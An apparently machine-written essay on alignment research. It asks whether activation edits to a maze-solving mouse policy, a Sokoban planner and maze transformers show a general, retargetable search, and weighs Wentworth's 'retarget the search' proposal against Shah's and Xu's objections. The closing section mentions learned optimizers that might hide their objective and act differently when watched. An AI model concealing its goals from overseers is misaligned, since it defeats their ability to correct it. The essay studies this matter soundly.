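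But in all these tests, the successful edits changed only the agent's route, and the plan still ended with boxes on targets. The closest thing to retargeting is an experiment in the 2024 study, where the researchers trained a probe to read which target the agent would fill next and then edited the activations to indicate a different one. The agent acted accordingly in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the lenient count. The probe was rather inaccurate (an F1 of 0.54), so the failure may only mean that the network doesn't store its next target in a form that such a probe can find. Success would have shown only that edits can redirect the agent from one real target to another.

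A stronger test would be to edit only the network's activations and make it push a box to an ordinary floor square. The kernels that extend routes respond to directions and obstacles, so they might well extend a route backward from any square where a route starts. But the weights that start these routes respond directly to targets in the picture, which feeds into every layer on every tick. Writing a false target into the memory once would therefore leave the real ones in place. A researcher would probably have to suppress the real targets' signals and repeat the edit throughout the level.

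Even then, the new goal would be a place to put a box. Bush and colleagues call the procedure a "domain-specific planning algorithm" and note that Sokoban is unusually well suited to searching from both ends, because boxes and targets are obvious starting points. The network also plans the agent's own movements, but mainly to reach boxes and push them. These studies therefore show a planner that handles many arrangements of one task, but leave open whether it could handle a different one.

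### Planning without memory, and planning in mazes

Planning in Sokoban may not require a memory like the DRC's. Bush and colleagues also trained a network without memory, made of 24 residual blocks with two convolutions each. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that a network can refine a plan from layer to layer within a single forward pass. The mouse's network has 15 convolutions instead of 48, which leaves far fewer layers for building a route this way, especially after an edit halfway through.

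Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in mazes. They trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food in random 13 by 13 mazes while avoiding ghosts. The probes that worked in Sokoban found little here, but probes limited to the next 16 steps did predict which squares the agent would visit. A shorter plan would make sense in this game, since the ghosts keep changing which paths are safe. The evidence comes only from probes of the agent's activations, and the researchers call it very preliminary.

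Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, trained a different recurrent network to reach a goal in mazes whose doors open and close at random. The start and goal positions were also random, so the agent couldn't just learn to head for one corner. It reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and its paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones, which averaged about 10 steps. Dang and Rawlinson argue that simple heuristics couldn't do this, but that is doubtful as a general rule, since the small transformer that Cohen and colleagues studied found nearly all shortest paths by comparing estimated distances.

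Dang and Rawlinson's other evidence comes from the network's internal state, which it updates repeatedly before each move. In one version, the state carried over from move to move, and in another it started from the same random values each time. The carried-over state began closer to its final value than the random one did, but it began farther away when a door had just changed. Dang and Rawlinson take this as a sign that the state contains a planned path, which the network can reuse. But a stored picture of the maze would produce the same pattern, because most of the maze also stays unchanged between moves. Their evidence for planning is therefore mostly behavioral. To separate the two explanations, one could try to decode the route from the state, then edit it and see whether the agent takes the new route.

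## Does successful retargeting show general search or a shallow heuristic?

### The proposal to retarget the search

The Sokoban network plans, but every plan researchers have seen in it ends with boxes on targets. John Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on whether a network's planner could plan for a different goal. He argues that researchers with good enough tools for reading networks could skip more complicated alignment schemes and "just retarget the search." They would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, then find the process inside the AI that turns goals into plans and set its goal to that concept.

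The proposal assumes natural abstraction, roughly the hypothesis that different systems learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts, so that the AI has something close to the human concept. It also assumes that training produces a general search that accepts new goals.

If both hold, the proposal solves the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Someone still has to choose a safe goal. Wentworth wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong choice of goal could be fatal. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't emerge before they retarget it.

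The edits to the mouse's network look like a small version of this, but the comparison holds only if the layers after the edit perform a search.

### Why a network might learn to search

johnswentworth expects general search in trained networks mainly because it is compact. A network that faces many different problems could store a separate rule for each, or a single procedure that works out the answer to all of them. The single procedure needs fewer weights, and training tends to find such solutions because more networks implement them. For example, suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible values each. A solution that fixes 20 of the weights leaves 80 free, so 10⁸⁰ different networks implement it. A solution that fixes 30 leaves only 10⁷⁰, and a random draw would be ten billion times less likely to find it. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued from compactness in *Risks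 from Learned Optimization* (2019).

Search is also more useful if it accepts any goal. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and a procedure that takes any two cities can plan both drives.

A search needs shortcuts because there are usually far too many plans to check. Wentworth argues that good shortcuts often depend on the environment but not much on the goal. One way to find them is to drop some of a problem's constraints and use the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a rough estimate of how far away the goal is, whichever square it is in.

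These arguments apply only partly to the mouse. Its training mazes varied a lot, which favors a compact way of finding routes. But the cheese was always in the same small region, so training didn't favor a method that accepts any destination. The network also runs only once per move, so it can't call the same procedure again on a smaller problem.

### Doubts about retargetable search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. Shah considers retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works and finds the arguments for it fairly weak.

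Shah also pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare a million, but it would first have to choose which million to consider. That step narrows the options by a factor of 10⁹⁴, and the final comparison narrows them by only another factor of 10⁶. If researchers change only the goal in the final comparison, the AI will still be choosing among plans that suited its old goal.

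Wentworth answered that a search doesn't have to guess and check, and that general shortcuts can narrow the options for many goals. Shah then asked what the whole system would look like, since nothing in training would keep the shortcuts general if the AI were one big search with one fixed goal. Wentworth had in mind a search that the AI calls repeatedly on subproblems, so it has to accept many goals even during training. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a smaller role.

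They also disagreed about whether someone who could read and edit an adult human's brain could easily retarget that person's search. Shah didn't think so. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, since people already take on all sorts of jobs and work out how to do them, although the result would be quite different from a normal human.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search could in principle look for moves that lead to any outcome, but it is fast because it has specialized ways of judging whether a move is likely to win, and tables of solved endgames. If its goal were changed to something about the number of its pawns, those judgments would no longer help and the tables would need recomputing. Xu expects most tasks to have specialized shortcuts like these, so he expects a retargeted AI to be much less capable than AIs that kept the goals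 they trained on.

Wentworth largely accepted that specialized systems are more efficient, but argued that most of the danger comes from general ones. Another reader thought a retargeted AI could be good enough even if it was inefficient, especially if researchers could retarget all the relevant AIs. Even if researchers couldn't usefully change a search's goal, as in the Stockfish example, the idea could have a more modest use. If they could read the goal, they could tell that training had produced the wrong one and start again.

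Turner, as mentioned earlier, also doubts that retargeting the search is practical for very capable AI.

### Two programs that accept a target

Two simple programs that steer a mouse through a maze can illustrate how much we can infer from a successful edit. Each stores its target as a pair of coordinates, column then row.

The flood program is a general route finder. It labels each square with its distance from the target, counted in steps through the corridors. The mouse always moves to the neighboring square with the lowest label.

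The compass program is a heuristic. At a fork, it scores each branch as the negative of the straight-line distance from the branch's first square to the target, plus 1 if the branch is on the route to the top-right corner. A separate routine finds that route in any maze but can't find routes to anywhere else. The mouse takes the branch with the higher score and follows it until it reaches the target, another fork or a dead end, where it stops.

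Suppose the maze is 3 by 3, with (1,1) at the bottom left and (3,3) at the top right. The mouse starts at (1,1) and can only go up to (1,2), where the corridor forks. One branch goes right to (2,2), a dead end. The other goes up to (1,3), along the top to (3,3), down to (3,1) and left to (2,1). This last square is next to the start, but a wall separates them.

| Target | Labels (up, right) | Flood program | Scores (up, right) | Compass program |
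|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2, 0 | Right | −0.41, 0 | Right |
| (2,3) | 1, 3 | Up | 0, −1 | Up |
| (3,3) | 2, 4 | Up | −1, −1.41 | Up |
| (3,2) | 3, 5 | Up | −1.24, −1 | Right, into the dead end |
| (2,1) | 5, 7 | Up | −1.24, −1 | Right, into the dead end |

A researcher can retarget either program by overwriting its coordinates. Changing the target from (2,3) to (2,2) makes both mice turn right at the fork instead of going up, so an observer who saw only this would learn nothing about which program was running.

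Further successes add evidence only slowly. The flood program reaches all eight squares other than the start, and the compass program reaches five. If a researcher picks one of the eight at random three times, the flood program reaches the target every time, and the compass program does so with a probability of (5/8)³, or about 24%. Three successes therefore favor the flood program by only about four to one. A single attempt at (2,1) would show which of the two programs the mouse is running.

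### Where the programs differ

The target at (2,1) is informative because the route to it starts by leading away from it. The flood program handles detours like this because it follows the corridors, but they send the compass program the wrong way.

A search is harder to recognize when it has too little time. Suppose the flood program can label only squares up to two steps from the target, and guesses when neither branch has a label. It then guesses at the fork for (3,2), (3,1) and (2,1), the same three targets that the compass program misses. So an agent that fails at distant targets may still be searching. If the limit is raised to five steps, the flood program gets all three right, while running the compass program for longer doesn't help. Gains from extra computation are therefore some evidence of search, although a heuristic that gradually improves its guesses could benefit too.

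A general search algorithm can also be sensitive to straight-line distance, so this sensitivity doesn't prove that the network uses a shallow heuristic. The A* algorithm, for example, often uses straight-line distance to estimate how far each square is from the target. It adds this estimate to the number of steps from the start and explores the square with the lowest total first. For the target (2,1), the total is 2 + 1 = 3 for (2,2) and 2 + 2.24 = 4.24 for (1,3). A* therefore explores (2,2) first, finds the dead end and switches to the other branch, all before the mouse has moved. The compass program uses the same distance but never checks for walls.

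Habits also make an agent better at reaching some targets than others. The compass program gets a bonus for the route to the corner, so it does better with targets along that route. The flood program treats all squares the same. If an agent reaches an unusual place as well as a familiar one the same number of steps away, it is probably not relying on a habit.

Finally, one can test the agent on a kind of goal that training never rewarded. Both programs accept only a place as a goal. The flood program can easily be extended to send the mouse to the nearest dead end, by labeling every dead end 0, but visiting all the dead ends by the shortest route would take a different procedure. Wentworth's definition of general search requires a fairly broad range of goals, so a general route finder that could reach every square would not necessarily qualify.

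### How the mouse does

The straight-line distance effect seems to count against search in the mouse, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues suggests. The paper lists a weight of −0.516 for this distance in the regression with three features, but +0.523 in the regression with all six useful features. The positive weight would mean that the mouse prefers cheese that is farther away in a straight line. The paper also reports that the sign of this weight was stable, so there may be a misprint.

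Even a solid effect would mostly concern how the mouse chooses a destination rather than how it finds a route. The regression predicts whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, and an agent could choose between them by how close each looks, then use a perfect search to get there. Studying the mouse's route-finding would require cases where it is clearly trying to reach a place and takes a wrong turn.

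The weak retargeting far from the route to the corner is better evidence of a heuristic. The compass program has the same weakness, while a flood program has it only if it runs out of time. Mini and colleagues measured how many steps each target was from the usual route, but not whether the way there was misleading, so their averages can't distinguish a compass program from a flood program that runs out of time.

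The edits may not cause this weakness, since the mouse also often ignores real cheese far from the corner. But a policy this limited does little to support the case for general search. If the later layers could find a route to any square marked as the target, the mouse should reach real cheese in the bottom right.

Someone who thinks the network searches could reply that it finds routes well but often chooses the wrong destination. On this view, editing the cheese-tracking channels changes only one influence on that choice, and the edit fails when the corner has a stronger influence.

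The summed direction channels give this reply some support. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* tested the "go up" channel at decision squares in 1,000 large mazes with cheese outside the historical goal region, choosing only cases with a strong signal. Going up led toward the cheese in 39% of them and toward the corner in 61%. It always led toward one or the other, so the signal reflects actual routes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a decision square often has only three exits, including the one the mouse came from, so there were few ways for the signal to be wrong.

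But the researcher thinks support for both directions reaches the final layers, which add it up, much as the compass program adds its bonus for the corner. If the network chose one destination and then searched for a route, we might expect it to have settled on a single direction by the last convolutional layer. This doesn't rule out planning, since the Sokoban network also keeps competing routes active for a while, but nobody has found a route of several moves represented in the mouse's network.

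The best evidence for something like search is that the mouse solves mazes it has never seen. In the largest mazes, the historical goal region is at least 40 moves from the start, with many forks along the way. In Monte M's map of the results from 10,000 random mazes, the mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in that region. The mouse has no memory, so it can't learn from its mistakes. If it took the wrong branch at a fork 90% of the time, it would do so nine times on average before taking the right one. With a dead end ten squares deep, that would use 180 of its 500 steps. The mouse would run out of steps after a few forks like that, so it must usually choose the right branch.

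A rule that relied only on straight-line distance could hardly do this. But the compass program also reaches the top-right corner in every new maze, and that ability doesn't help it reach other places. The mouse may well have learned a similar routine, since training rewarded only routes to the top right.

The regularity of the mazes may have made this routine easier to learn. With coordinates counted from zero, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, so only about half of the squares vary from maze to maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* questions whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel at all. A floor with no walls is the easiest case for the flood program, yet *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that cheese on an open floor mostly affected the mouse's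 moves when the mouse was nearby.

The other two tests reveal little about the mouse. All the published edits involve goals that are locations, so nobody knows what the mouse would do with another kind of goal. It also can't do more computation before a move.

The mouse seems to have a good but specialized way of getting to the top right, combined with an attraction to cheese that is strongest in familiar situations. The edits mostly move that attraction to another location. The mouse does more than head in a fixed direction, but the evidence that it uses a general search that can target any square is weak.

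### Transformers and the Sokoban network

The other networks do better on some of these tests, although researchers haven't run all the tests on any of them.

| System | Winding detours | Unusual destinations | New kinds of goal | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood program | Yes | Yes | Only with changes to the program | Helps until the labels reach the mouse |
| Compass program | Often fails | Often fails | No | No effect |
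| Mouse | Good toward the top right, doubtful elsewhere | Weak | Untested | Not possible in this network |
| Maze transformers | Good in small mazes | Targets varied in training | Untested | Untested |
| Sokoban network | Good, with some errors | Handles new arrangements of boxes and targets | Untested | Helps |

Stan and Terry, the maze transformers, had to reach varied targets in training, so they can't rely on always heading for the same corner. But their success doesn't show how they find routes. They might just compare estimated distances, like the transformer that Cohen and colleagues studied.

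A heuristic like this blurs the distinction between the two toy programs. With a good estimate of the distance through the corridors and no bonus for the corner, the compass program would pass almost every test that the flood program passes. The distinction then depends on how the network gets the estimate. If it computes the estimate afresh for each maze by passing information between connected squares, it is doing much of what a search does, but if it relies on recognizing familiar shapes, it will fail when the shapes change. *Searching for Search* argues that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest, so there may be no sharp boundary between search and heuristics.

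The case for search is strongest for the Sokoban network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The edits to the network's plans are good evidence that the plans influence its actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative, and comes mostly from examples where it appears to drop a bad route before following it.

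The network's training history also supports this. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately they could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it tended to solve when given extra computing time. Both measures could rise simply because the network gets better at the game, but we would also expect them to be linked if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

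The structure that Taufeeque and colleagues found inside the network partly matches Wentworth's prediction. The weights that extend routes depend on the game's rules, not on where the boxes should end up, so they resemble the goal-independent shortcuts he expects.

Editing one activation is often enough to redirect the mouse, whereas attempts to change the Sokoban network's next target mostly failed. If successful retargeting were good evidence of search, we would expect the Sokoban network to be the easiest to retarget. A poor probe may explain some of the failures, but the Sokoban network also keeps receiving the real targets from the picture, which compete with the edit. Nothing in the input competes with an edit to the mouse's network. The success of an edit therefore depends heavily on how information flows through the network, whether or not the network searches.

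### A narrow planner with a replaceable target

A third possibility is that a network could plan well for one kind of goal and have a slot for the details, such as which square to reach. The flood program works this way, and the Sokoban network probably comes close, although nobody has shown that researchers can fill its slot by hand. The mouse may have a similar slot for the cheese's position but a much weaker planner, except when it is heading to the top right.

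Wentworth's proposal would work on a narrow planner only for goals that the planner's goal slot can represent. One could retarget a Sokoban planner to put a box somewhere else, but probably not to leave the boxes as they are unless someone needs them moved. Concepts such as "what the user intends" are even less like a board position. For the proposal to work, the AI's training would have to include goals varied enough to require a slot that can represent such concepts.

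A network could also combine a real search with heuristics that limit which plans it considers, as Shah expects. Retargeting would then work for goals whose good plans resemble those from training, and fail for others. Such a network would behave much like the mouse, which readily goes to targets near its usual route but ignores many others. Partial success is therefore compatible with several designs, and telling them apart requires examining how the failures arise.

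### Bundles of heuristics or unified optimizers?

The mouse and the Sokoban network support different sides of a larger dispute about what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes how training could produce a system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, and some researchers worry that such a system could hide its objective until it was able to act on it. Others expect trained networks to be bundles of heuristics, with no single goal to hide. The mouse supports the second view, because it competently pursues different destinations in different situations and nobody has found one goal that explains them all. The Sokoban network is a counterexample to the claim that training produces only heuristics. But neither network is much evidence about hidden goals, since nothing in a maze or a box puzzle rewards an agent for keeping track of its own training or behaving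 differently when someone is watching. Large models also train on far more varied tasks, which makes general search more useful to them, and they can reason in writing for many steps, whereas the mouse gets one pass through fifteen convolutions. A large model could therefore contain a general search even though the mouse doesn't, and editing a single layer might not be enough to retarget it.
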